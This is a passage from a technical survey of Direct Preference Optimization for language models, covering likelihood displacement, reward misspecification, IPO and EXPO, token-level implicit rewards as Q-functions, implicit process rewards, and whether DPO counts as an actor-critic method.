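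Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical problem for DPO and its variants.

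Someone who checked the implicit reward only on the training pairs would not detect the Llama failure, because the gap between chosen and rejected scores grows as it should. A falling chosen score is a warning sign that probability has moved to other responses, but identifying them requires new samples from the model.

### When the policy cannot represent the reward

Rafailov and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality. The theorem guarantees that a suitable probability distribution exists, but Korbak and colleagues' warning that a real network may be unable to represent such a distribution also applies here. A language model has billions of parameters, but the number of possible responses is vastly larger, so the model's implicit rewards cover only a small part of the space of reward functions.

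Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what happens when the true reward lies outside that part. They prove that DPO then finds the expressible reward whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, in the sense of minimising

Σ n · KL( true preference probabilities ‖ learned preference probabilities )

The sum runs over pairs of responses, and n is the number of times each pair appears in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, every mix of pairs gives the same solution, provided the pairs connect all the responses. Otherwise the solution depends on the mix.

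The example has one prompt, three responses and a single parameter θ. The responses D, E and F have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. F's implicit reward is always halfway between those of D and E, but its true reward is the lowest, so no value of θ ranks all three correctly. The table shows the best fit for three mixes of data, with unlimited labels and perfect optimisation.

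| Comparisons in the data | Learned reward for D | For E | For F | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all D against F | 1 | −1 | 0 | D, F, E |
| Almost all D against E | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | E, F, D |
| Equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0 | E, F, D |

In the first row, DPO matches the true gap of 1 between D and F, but it can only do so by pushing down E, the best response, which ends up last. At β = 10 the fitted θ is 0.1, and the policy's expected true reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. Reinforcement learning on the true rewards, with the same one-parameter policy, would give a θ of about −0.05 and raise the expected reward to about 2.02.

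The example rules out several familiar explanations, because the data are unlimited, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimiser is perfect and the reference model covers every response equally. But it relies on an extremely restricted policy, and the general analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near the reference model. The proof does not show how far a large language model is from expressing the true reward, which has to be measured empirically. The comparison with reinforcement learning also assumes that the first stage learned the reward accurately, although an explicit reward model is also a finite network and may not be able to express it exactly.

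The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward inside the loss, with each response in the training data having its own δ. A penalty restricts these numbers to combinations that would not, to a first approximation, change which policy is optimal. In the example, D and E must therefore have the same δ. The true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 then split into −0.5, 0.5 and 0 from the policy and 2.5, 2.5 and 1 from the δ values. The fit is exact for any mix of pairs, and θ is about −0.05, as in reinforcement learning.

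Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. This is clearer evidence for the method than for the diagnosis behind it, because the extra variables AuxDPO adds for each response could also help by absorbing noise in the labels.

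AuxDPO improves the policy, but the log-ratio does not reflect the preferences any better. In the example, it still ranks F above D. The missing information is in the δ values, which exist only for responses in the training data.

### When every label agrees

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that labellers prefer the first to the second. The gap is 1.39 if they prefer the first 80% of the time, 4.60 at 99%, 6.91 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that this unbounded growth undermines the KL penalty. The penalty restrains the policy less as preferences approach certainty, and if labellers always prefer one response, the optimal policy gives the other a probability of zero, however large β is.

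Small samples often make a preference look certain when it isn't. If the true preference rate is 80%, three independent labellers will all favour the better response about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Many datasets have just one label per pair, so every observed rate is 100%. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong et al., 2025) shows that, in that case, the policies minimising the DPO loss are independent of the reference model for every positive β.

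In practice, trained models still resemble their reference models. Hu and colleagues attribute this to constraints outside the loss, such as early stopping. This weakens the usual interpretation of the score because, with one label per pair, the size of a gap depends partly on how long training lasted and on how the pair interacts with the rest of the data. In the GPT-2 run described above, the average gap in log-probability was 54.0 after 100 epochs and 128.6 after 1,000, though the labels did not change.

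Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is more robust here because its explicit reward model usually underfits, partly through deliberate regularisation. This apparent defect keeps the rewards finite even when the labels are unanimous, so the KL penalty in the second stage can still balance them. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the probability of being preferred in place of the log-odds. Its loss for a pair is

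( log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) − 1/(2β) )²

IPO sets a finite target for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so widening the gap without limit does not lower the loss. After multiplying by β, the target gap in implicit reward is 0.5 for a pair whose labels all agree, and the best gap for an isolated pair with an 80% preference rate is 0.3. The gap therefore reflects a win rate instead of a difference in Bradley-Terry reward. IPO also does not fix the absolute level of the implicit reward, and Razin and colleagues found similar likelihood displacement when they used it in place of DPO.

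Hu and colleagues go further and argue for dropping the implicit reward. One of their objections is that DPO cannot preserve a good policy. Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and people prefer the first 80% of the time. They regard this policy as already optimal because its probabilities match the preferences. But the two responses start with equal implicit rewards, and DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between them. At β = 1, it would raise the first response's probability to 0.94. They prove that no loss in a broad family including DPO and IPO can both improve a policy on prompts where it is poor and preserve it where it is optimal in this sense.

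Whether that is a fault depends on the goal. The policy should stay at 0.8 if it is meant to reproduce the spread of human preferences, but move to 0.94 if it is meant to maximise reward under a KL penalty. Ideal RLHF would also move it to 0.94, so the complaint applies to the objective that DPO and RLHF share as much as to the implicit reward.

Their replacement, EXPO, comes in two versions. The first fits the policy's relative probabilities directly to the preference rates and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The second fits them to a weighted average of the preference rates and the reference model's relative probabilities. In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, EXPO with a very weak penalty converged close to those values, while DPO and IPO put nearly all the probability on the first response. With a 2.8-billion-parameter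 Pythia model trained on human dialogue preferences, GPT-4 judged both versions better than DPO.

The first version still has a form of implicit reward. Its preference term is −log σ( log π(y_c | x) − log π(y_r | x) ), which is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's log-probability as the score. The reference model now appears in a separate penalty instead of the score, so unanimous labels cannot cancel its influence.

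## The implicit reward read token by token

Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, its implicit reward is a sum, with one term β log(π/π_ref) for each token. Any program that computes the DPO loss also computes these token scores. The derivation in the earlier sections does not show what a single score measures, because it treats the whole response as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss with each token as an action, which gives each token score a definite meaning.

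### The token-level decision process

As before, the state s is the prompt with the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state, s′. Each episode starts from a prompt and finishes when the model writes its end-of-sequence token. A reward r(s, a) can attach to any token, and the Bradley-Terry model applies to the totals:

P(y_c preferred to y_r | x) = σ( Σ r(s, a) over the tokens of y_c − Σ r(s, a) over the tokens of y_r )

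The only random step in this process is the model's choice of each token, and a text can never return to an earlier state once a token is added. The possible texts therefore form a tree, and the results below depend on this structure.

RLHF already optimises the policy token by token, although its reward model scores only finished responses. Rafailov and colleagues call this an interesting contradiction. PPO assigns the score to the last token, and each earlier token receives only its share of the KL penalty.

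### From the soft Bellman equation to the token score

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. With a KL penalty the equation takes a "soft" form. For the optimal policy,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a)/β )

with V equal to zero once the response is complete. The term β log π_ref is half of the KL penalty. The other half, −β log π, rewards the policy for staying random, which is why V is a logarithm of summed exponentials and not simply the largest Q. As β shrinks towards zero, V approaches that maximum. The optimal policy is

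π*(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β )

This is the closed form from the derivation of the DPO loss, applied to one token at a time. Taking logarithms gives β log π*(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the expression for Q and moving the reference term to the left gives

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

A token's score is its reward plus the change in value it causes. When the reward arrives only at the end, the score of every earlier token equals the change in value.

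The right-hand side is an advantage: what the token earns now and makes possible later, minus what the policy could already expect. It differs slightly from the ordinary advantage defined earlier, because V here already allows for the KL penalty on future tokens. The token scores at any point average, under the policy, to β times the KL divergence there instead of to zero. (The Q of Rafailov and colleagues includes the reference term, so their Q minus V is β log π*, and the log-ratio is what remains after removing β log π_ref.)

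Summing the scores along a response cancels every intermediate value, because each one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the total reward minus V(x), the value at the prompt. Since V(x) equals β log Z(x), the implicit reward is the same as before. V(x) cancels between two responses to the same prompt, just as Z(x) did, so the DPO loss is also unchanged.

### A two-token example

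Suppose every response has two tokens, each either a or b. The reference model gives each token a probability of one half, and β is 1. The reward comes at the end of the response and is ln 4 for "aa" and 0 for anything else.

Working backwards, we get a value of ln(½ × 4 + ½ × 1) = ln 2.5, about 0.916, after a first a. After a first b no reward can be gained, so the value is 0. At the start the value is ln(½ × 2.5 + ½ × 1) = ln(7/4), about 0.560.

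| Text so far | Next token | Optimal probability | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | a | 0.714 | 0.357 |
| (nothing) | b | 0.286 | −0.560 |
| a | a | 0.8 | 0.470 |
| a | b | 0.2 | −0.916 |
| b | a | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | b | 0.5 | 0 |

The scores for "aa" add up to 0.827, and those for each of the other three responses add up to −0.560. Each total is lower than the response's true reward by ln(7/4), the value at the start.

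The first token earns no reward of its own, but an initial "a" scores 0.357 because it keeps the good response possible and so receives credit for the final reward. The token scores also distinguish "ab" from "ba", which have equally bad totals. "ab" goes wrong at its second token and "ba" at its first. The "a" in "ba" scores zero, although a second "a" scores 0.470 when the first token is also "a". A low token score therefore marks where the prospects got worse, and text after an irreversible mistake can look harmless.

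### Potential-based shaping

The same policy is also optimal for rewards given at other points in the response. Suppose the model received a reward of 1 for opening with *a*, then 0.386 for a second *a* or −1 for a *b*. The totals for the four responses, the optimal policy and all six token scores would be the same as before. Nobody could tell from the scores which of the two rewards was the original.

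This is an instance of potential-based shaping. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, and shaping changes a reward by the difference in potential across each step:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 1 after a first token *a* and 0 elsewhere. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues add that it also leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, provided the values at the ends of responses are zero, because the potentials then cancel along each response as the values do.

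The token score is a shaped reward, with the optimal V as its potential. It belongs to the same class as the original per-token reward but equals it only if V stays constant from one token to the next. Equivalent rewards can differ by one number for each partial response, so the ambiguity is much larger than it was for whole responses, where they differed by one number for each prompt. DPO again picks out a single member of the class, the one for which the average of exp(score/β) under the reference model is 1 at every token.

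A language model produces its next-token probabilities from raw scores called logits. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in the token process. They conclude that a language model's logits are always the optimal Q-function for some reward. This is the token-level counterpart of the fact that any two language models define a reward. DPO is meant to select the Q-function whose reward fits the labels.

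### Evidence of credit assignment

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a trained model's token scores behave like this by editing a summary by hand. They used their 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained with DPO on Reddit summaries. The writer of the original post had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The edited summary had an offer of $250,000 for a management position. The tokens carrying the two errors received low scores, while the scores of the surrounding tokens barely changed. The second error stood out even though it came after the first. In two more posts, the low scores fell on an invented "busted knee" and a wrongly inserted "iPhone".

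The labels used to train this model compared whole summaries, so the scores must have become specific to particular words through training on many different pairs. This result is encouraging, but three edited summaries are too few to estimate an error rate. The edits were also blatant, each replacing a detail that the post stated outright. The researchers describe the result as qualitative and ask for a larger study.

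Their other experiment used beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step and extends the most probable ones. If the policy is optimal, the total log-probability of a partial response equals, up to a constant, its reward so far plus the reference terms and the value of the state it has reached. Searching for probable text with a DPO model is then equivalent to searching for high reward guided by a value function. On 256 test prompts, judged by GPT-4, using five beams instead of one raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to rate longer text higher.

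Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation, in which the search finds text that scores well on the learned reward but isn't good. A 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on the same data behaved similarly. Its summaries improved with two beams but became longer and worse with more. The theory predicts this similarity because it applies to any policy that is optimal under the KL-regularised objective, however the policy was trained. But beam search tests the total reward for a summary more than how that reward is divided among tokens, and searching for more probable text might improve summaries for reasons unrelated to reward.

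### What whole-response labels leave open

If a policy matched the ideal probabilities for every possible response, its token scores would follow, because the probabilities of complete responses determine those of each token. No dataset comes close to determining all these probabilities, since each preference label constrains only the difference between two sums of token scores, one for each response in the pair.

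In the two-token example, suppose the data compare only "aa" with "ba", and labellers prefer "aa" 80% of the time. The optimal policy in the table fits these labels perfectly. A policy that writes "a" first with probability 0.8 and then chooses the second token at random fits them equally well, so it has the same DPO loss. But this policy gives the first "a" in "aa" a score of 0.470 and the second a score of 0. It also gives "ab" a total of 0.470, when the correct figure is −0.560. Adding comparisons between "aa" and "ab" would rule this policy out, but the data would still not determine the probability of "bb".

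In a real network, the outcome in such cases depends on the shared parameters. If wrong salaries appear in many rejected summaries with otherwise unremarkable wording, lowering the probability of wrong salaries is a simple way to fit all the labels together. This probably explains the result for the edited Reddit summary. The network is still extrapolating from the pairs, though, and this can go wrong when a harmless feature regularly accompanies the errors. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that how closely the learned advantage matches the true one depends on the training data.

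Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, focus on the openings of responses. A large reward gap between two complete responses does not guarantee any gap between their first few tokens, yet a model generates those tokens first and conditions the rest on them. The researchers truncated 1,000 pairs of UltraFeedback responses at various points, had models complete the fragments, and scored the results with a reward model. Even short fragments of preferred responses led to higher-scoring completions than fragments of the rejected ones, and the difference grew more slowly as the fragments got longer.

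Their method, POET, therefore trims the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before running DPO. The shaping identity supports this in principle, because the summed token scores of a fragment already include the value of the state where it stops. In the two-token example, the scores of the fragments "a" and "b" differ by 0.916, so a labeller who judged them by what they lead to would prefer "a" 71% of the time. POET has no such labels for fragments, so it reuses the labels for whole responses, which remain correct in 91 to 98% of cases according to a reward model.

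With a base version of Llama 3, trimming raised DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test, from 16.9% to 28.4%. The results for an instruction-tuned Llama 3 were mixed. The corrected win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the uncorrected one fell from 63.3% to 58.2%, and the model's score on the Arena-Hard test fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Its answers also became shorter, so trimming changes their length as well as the quality of their openings.

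### Process rewards without step labels

The token scores are mainly used in practice for mathematical reasoning. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Training a process reward model normally requires step-by-step labels. According to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the usual label is the position of the first wrong step, because the correctness of later steps is ambiguous. Hiring people to label solutions is expensive. The automatic alternative is to sample several continuations from every step and count how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, this takes 80 samples per problem.

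Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that a model trained only on outcomes can supply step scores if its reward has the log-ratio form. Let q be the running total of token scores up to some point in a response. Then

q = β log E[ exp( r̂(y)/β ) ]

where r̂(y) is the implicit reward of the complete response and the average runs over the reference model's continuations from that point. In the two-token example, the two responses that begin with a have implicit rewards of ln(16/7) and ln(4/7). The average of their exponentials is 10/7, whose logarithm is 0.357, the score of the first a. For fixed final rewards, q lies between the plain average over continuations, which it approaches as β grows, and the maximum, which it approaches as β shrinks. The score of a step is the change in q from its beginning to its end.

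The identity does not depend on the loss. Yuan and colleagues obtained step scores from DPO, from two related methods and from a cross-entropy loss, which needs only a right-or-wrong label for each solution instead of pairs. But the identity does not guarantee good step scores, because it averages the model's own implicit reward rather than the chance of a correct answer. Errors in r̂ on complete solutions therefore carry over to the step scores.

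They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight sampled solutions each. The trained models chose the best of up to 64 solutions to problems from MATH, a competition-level test, rating each solution by its worst step. These models beat a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, a method that samples continuations to label steps, with less than 1/38 of its training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the results further.

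This is good evidence that the scores help to select solutions, but weaker evidence that they locate mistakes, since they can rank solutions correctly overall while penalising the wrong step. When the scoring model started from a strong model with earlier preference training, leaving out the reference model reduced accuracy little or not at all. This complicates the advantage reading, because without the reference model the score is just a log-probability and the identity above no longer applies to it.

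Researchers also disagree about what a step score should be. Yuan and colleagues use the change in Q, whereas *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) uses Q itself. The latter paper describes writing rewards in terms of Q as "an age-old trick". *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls any method without step labels "implicit", including some that don't use log-ratios.

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built these scores into a reinforcement learning loop called PRIME. It begins with three copies of one fine-tuned model, which serve as the policy, the scoring model and the frozen reference. The policy generates four solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers. PRIME keeps the problems of medium difficulty and updates the scoring model using the results of these checks. It then computes a score for every token,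 combines the scores with the check results to estimate advantages, and updates the policy with PPO's loss.

The difficulty filter helps by removing problems that the reference model always solves. Its solutions to such a problem should all get positive scores, but the normalisation condition makes that impossible. A right-or-wrong loss would therefore push the scoring model towards a target it cannot reach.

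Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME reached the same training reward as an otherwise similar method that used outcomes alone in 40% of the training steps. Each step took 680 seconds rather than 531, so PRIME took about half as long overall. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 over seven mathematics and programming tests, compared with 36.9 for the method that used outcomes alone.

The scoring model had to be updated during training. A fixed scoring model, trained beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions, was accurate at first but grew steadily worse at telling the policy's right solutions from its wrong ones. A scoring model that started from the plain fine-tuned model and learned only from the policy's current solutions gave better results. The accuracy of token scores on one set of responses therefore does not reliably predict their accuracy after a policy has been trained against them.

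Cui and colleagues also tried using the running total q as a value estimate, subtracting it from the checked outcome. This worked much worse than adding up the remaining token scores as rewards. They conclude that such models are better as reward models than as value models, which matters for whether a DPO model could be useful as a critic. But the two versions are more similar than that conclusion suggests. Without discounting, the remaining scores add up to the response's total implicit reward minus q, so the better version also subtracts q and differs only in adding the total. It may do better simply because the total and q are on the same scale, whereas the checked outcome is 0 or 1.

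*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a rival to methods that add up token scores. PURE's premise is that summing imperfect step rewards compounds their errors and lets a policy exploit steps with undeservedly high scores. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends implicit rewards to agents that act over many turns. Its method trains the scoring model with a DPO-style loss on pairs of whole trajectories and uses the previous version of the policy as the reference, so it can also handle tasks whose outcomes are not simply right or wrong.

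### Rewards read from a model's logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, dispense with the preference data as well as the step labels. They treat the logits of an ordinary language model as a Q-function and run the soft Bellman equation backwards to get what they call the endogenous reward:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here α takes the place of β, V comes from the logits by the same log-sum-exp formula, and there is no reference model. The justification given is that next-token prediction has the same solutions as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the people who wrote the training text are experts acting almost optimally for a hidden reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists near-optimal demonstrations among the assumptions. That may be reasonable for curated solutions, but for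 text from the web it amounts to assuming that common text is good.

The logits carry less information than the formula suggests. Adding the same number to every logit at a given point changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, but it does change V there, and with it the rewards of neighbouring tokens. The logits are one solution among infinitely many, although *LC-ERD* (2026) concludes from the matching solutions that they "are inherently" the soft Q-functions. Li and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would not reveal the true reward, and they restrict their guarantees to comparisons between complete responses. For those, the V terms cancel, leaving the log-probability of the response plus a constant for the prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks whole responses by how likely the model is to write them.

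The endogenous reward worked surprisingly well for judging responses. On RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.2% using this reward. The best explicitly trained reward model in the comparison scored 70.1%, and the best method that prompted the same Qwen model for a verdict scored 64.6%. But the endogenous reward's accuracy was 84.7% on chat and only 49.4% on the benchmark's hard comparisons, no better than guessing. The best prompted method reached 57.8% on those comparisons.

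Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward, and its average over five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. This training adds no new information about correctness. It makes responses that were already probable more so, which helps if the model usually fails by losing the thread, as in their example of a solution that turns into nonsense and stray Python code. They prove that a second round would change nothing, and warn that the method could amplify the model's existing biases. DPO's score, by contrast, subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so a stock phrase does not score highly just because it was already common before preference training.

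### Token scores inside DPO and its variants

Other researchers use the token scores in further preference training. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a small model with DPO, use it to score every token in a larger dataset, and then train the main model on only 30% of the tokens, taking the highest-scoring ones from chosen responses and the lowest-scoring ones from rejected responses. This outperformed training on all tokens, even when the main model had up to 16.8 times as many parameters as the small one.

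*TGDPO* keeps all the tokens and weights them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) run DPO once to get token scores r̂, then train again with each token's log-ratio weighted by 1 + αr̂ in the chosen response and 1 − αr̂ in the rejected one, where α is a positive constant. A token with a higher score counts for more in a chosen response and less in a rejected one. In one setting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TGDPO had a win rate of 34.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 30.4% for DPO. When training continued until the loss converged, DPO's win rate fell to 17.9% and TGDPO's stayed at 34.3%.

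The derivation is less rigorous than DPO's. With unequal weights, the partition functions no longer cancel. Zhu and colleagues drop them because, they argue, these terms do not depend on the policy and so cannot change which of two policies fits a pair better. That is true for a single pair, but over a whole dataset the dropped terms would change how strongly each pair affects the gradient, and therefore the policy that training converges to.

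It is also unclear how much the accuracy of the token scores matters. Scores from a poorly tuned first model, which won 34.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, led to a final win rate of 42.8%. Scores from a better one, which won 41.7%, led to 43.9%. Zhu and colleagues present this as robustness. It could equally mean that the gain comes from weighting tokens unevenly in a roughly sensible way, and that the scores need not be good estimates of an advantage.

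The reading depends on which policy's advantage is meant, as an earlier variant shows. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask how to improve on the reference model at one token, assuming that the reference model will write everything after it. In the two-token example, a first a is then worth half of ln 4, about 0.693, because the reference model follows it with another a only half the time. The best first-token probability for a is 2/3 instead of 5/7, and its log-ratio is 0.288 instead of 0.357.

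In this version, the log-ratio differs even from the reference model's advantage, which is 0.347 for a first "a", by the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy at that token. This divergence does not cancel between two responses that pass through different states. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a correction to the DPO loss for the divergence accumulated along each response, and report a better balance between quality and diversity than DPO on film reviews and dialogue. Each derivation is valid for the objective it starts from. The plain DPO loss corresponds to the derivation that assumes the policy is also optimal at every later token, but a model partway through training does not meet the assumptions of either derivation.

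## Whether DPO is an actor-critic method

If a DPO model's logits form a Q-function, the same network both chooses tokens and estimates how good they are. Reinforcement learning often splits these jobs between an actor and a critic, so DPO resembles an actor-critic method with the two parts merged. Merging them is legitimate and has precedents, but DPO leaves out most of what a critic does during training.

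### Four conditions

In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis define an actor-critic method as one that uses simulation to learn a value function, the critic, and then uses the critic to update the policy, the actor. They contrast it with two simpler kinds of method. An actor-only method adjusts the policy's parameters directly, using simulation to estimate how each parameter affects performance. These estimates can vary widely, and the method makes new ones after every policy change without using the old ones. A critic-only method learns an approximate solution to the Bellman equation and derives its policy from that.

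The two parts meet in the policy gradient, the direction in which a change of parameters most improves the policy's expected performance J:

∇J = E[ Q^π(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

The average is over states and actions that the policy produces. Q^π is the current policy's Q-function, so it changes whenever the policy does. Konda and Tsitsiklis update the critic in larger steps than the actor so that the critic's estimate tracks these changes.

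Their account implies four conditions:

1. The method represents a policy.
2. It estimates the value of that policy.
3. It learns the estimate from the policy's own behaviour.
4. It uses the estimate to update the policy.

Some texts use "actor-critic" more loosely, for any method that learns approximations of both a policy and a value function. DPO comes closer to meeting that definition, which does not restrict which policy's value the function estimates or where the data come from.

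### PPO's critic and its reward model

PPO, as used in RLHF, meets all four conditions. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists four models that the pipeline has to coordinate: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. In each training round, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and the program subtracts a KL penalty at every token. The critic, a value network, predicts the remaining reward at every token. The program compares these predictions with the rewards that followed to compute an advantage A for each token.

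PPO then updates the policy by maximising the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range, from 0.8 to 1.2 if ε is 0.2, which removes the incentive to move further in one round. The program also trains the critic to predict the observed rewards better, and the next round starts with fresh responses.

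The critic and the reward model are easy to confuse because both are usually language models with a linear layer that outputs one number. The reward model estimates rewards, which stay the same when the policy changes, whereas the critic estimates values, which change with the policy. The reward model learns from preference labels before reinforcement learning starts and normally stays frozen after that, while the critic learns from the policy's own responses throughout reinforcement learning.

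A developer can also use a reward model without a critic, or a critic without a reward model. When a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, for example, PPO needs a critic but no reward model. So even if a language model were a reward model in the strongest sense, as the DPO paper's subtitle says it secretly is, that would not make it a critic. The argument for calling DPO actor-critic has to rest on the Q-function reading.

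### Arguments for the label

*ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) explicitly describes DPO as a KL-regularised actor-critic method. Zhang starts from the KL-regularised objective that DPO shares with RLHF, sets the advantage equal to the reward, and temporarily ignores the KL penalty. The remaining goal is to maximise the expected advantage of the policy's responses, which is also the goal of actor-critic training.

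Replacing the advantage with the reward matters little here, since for whole responses the two differ by a constant for each prompt. Dropping the KL penalty is more serious, because DPO's closed form exists only with the penalty. The remaining expectation is over responses from the current policy, but DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. Actor-only methods also maximise expected reward, so sharing that goal does not show that a method has a critic.

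Older work on entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random or close to a reference, provides a better argument. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, start with a network that outputs Q-values and derive the policy from them. For a single action, such as a whole response, their relation in the notation used here is

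Q(x, y) = V(x) + β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The second term has the form of DPO's implicit reward. Soft Q-learning trains the network to predict the observed reward r by minimising ½(Q − r)². Schulman and colleagues substitute the expression for Q into this loss and differentiate. If the responses come from the current policy, the gradient splits into two parts:

β × (a policy gradient step on expected reward minus the KL penalty) + (a step that fits V to the policy's average penalised reward)

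These are the actor's update and the critic's update. A method that appears only to predict rewards is therefore also doing actor-critic training, with one set of Q-values as both actor and critic. The result extends to sequences of actions. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (Richemond, 2017) gives a shorter argument that is rigorous for single actions and heuristic in general. Only the single-action case matters for the standard form of DPO.

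The equivalence requires a weight of 1/β on the critic's part of the loss, which can be too high in practice. In experiments on Atari games, Schulman and colleagues set β to 0.01, which implies a weight of 100, whereas they had found that a weight of 0.5 worked well in ordinary actor-critic training. The higher weight made learning unstable for both methods.

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, come even closer to DPO. They prove that the optimal policy and its values satisfy an equation along every possible path, whether or not the policy would have taken it. With a KL penalty and a complete response as the path, the equation becomes

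V(x) = r(x, y) − β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Summing a response's token scores earlier gave the same relation. Nachum and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy and a value function must be optimal if they satisfy their equation at every step. Their algorithm, path consistency learning, minimises the squared error in the equation using both new and stored experience.

One version, Unified PCL, derives the policy and the values from a single model. Nachum and colleagues call this a new actor-critic paradigm in which "the actor itself can serve as its own critic". DPO can be derived from Unified PCL in two steps. First, subtracting the equations for two responses to the same prompt removes V(x), so the true reward gap equals the implicit one. Second, because nobody observes the true gap, the Bradley-Terry model links it to the preference label.

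The resemblance is real, and it rules out the simplest objection to calling DPO an actor-critic method, which is that DPO has only one network. But Nachum and colleagues were already using the term loosely. They point out that the critic in a standard actor-critic method must track the value of the current policy as it changes, but theirs need not, because the path equation describes the optimal policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an overview of the field, makes the same distinction between the "softmax" consistency of path consistency learning and the "average" consistency of on-policy actor-critic methods. Path consistency learning also observes rewards and gathers new experience, and DPO does neither.

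### What DPO leaves out

Half of Schulman and colleagues' gradient trains the value function V, and this half gives their method its critic. DPO has no counterpart to it, because the two steps from path consistency to DPO cancel V from the loss, at the prompt and at every token before the end of the response.

The implicit reward can't act as a critic for the policy that defines it. A critic is useful because it can identify actions that are better than the policy's average, and so indicate how the policy should change. But any policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward under the usual KL penalty, so optimising that reward would return the same policy. This holds at every stage of training, however bad the policy is. All of a DPO model's improvement comes from the labels, and the implicit reward only determines how strongly each label counts.

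PPO updates the actor and the critic towards different targets, so the critic's estimates of the actor's returns can be inaccurate but can also be used to improve the actor. A DPO step changes the policy and its implicit reward together, so DPO has no separate stage in which an estimate is used to improve the policy.

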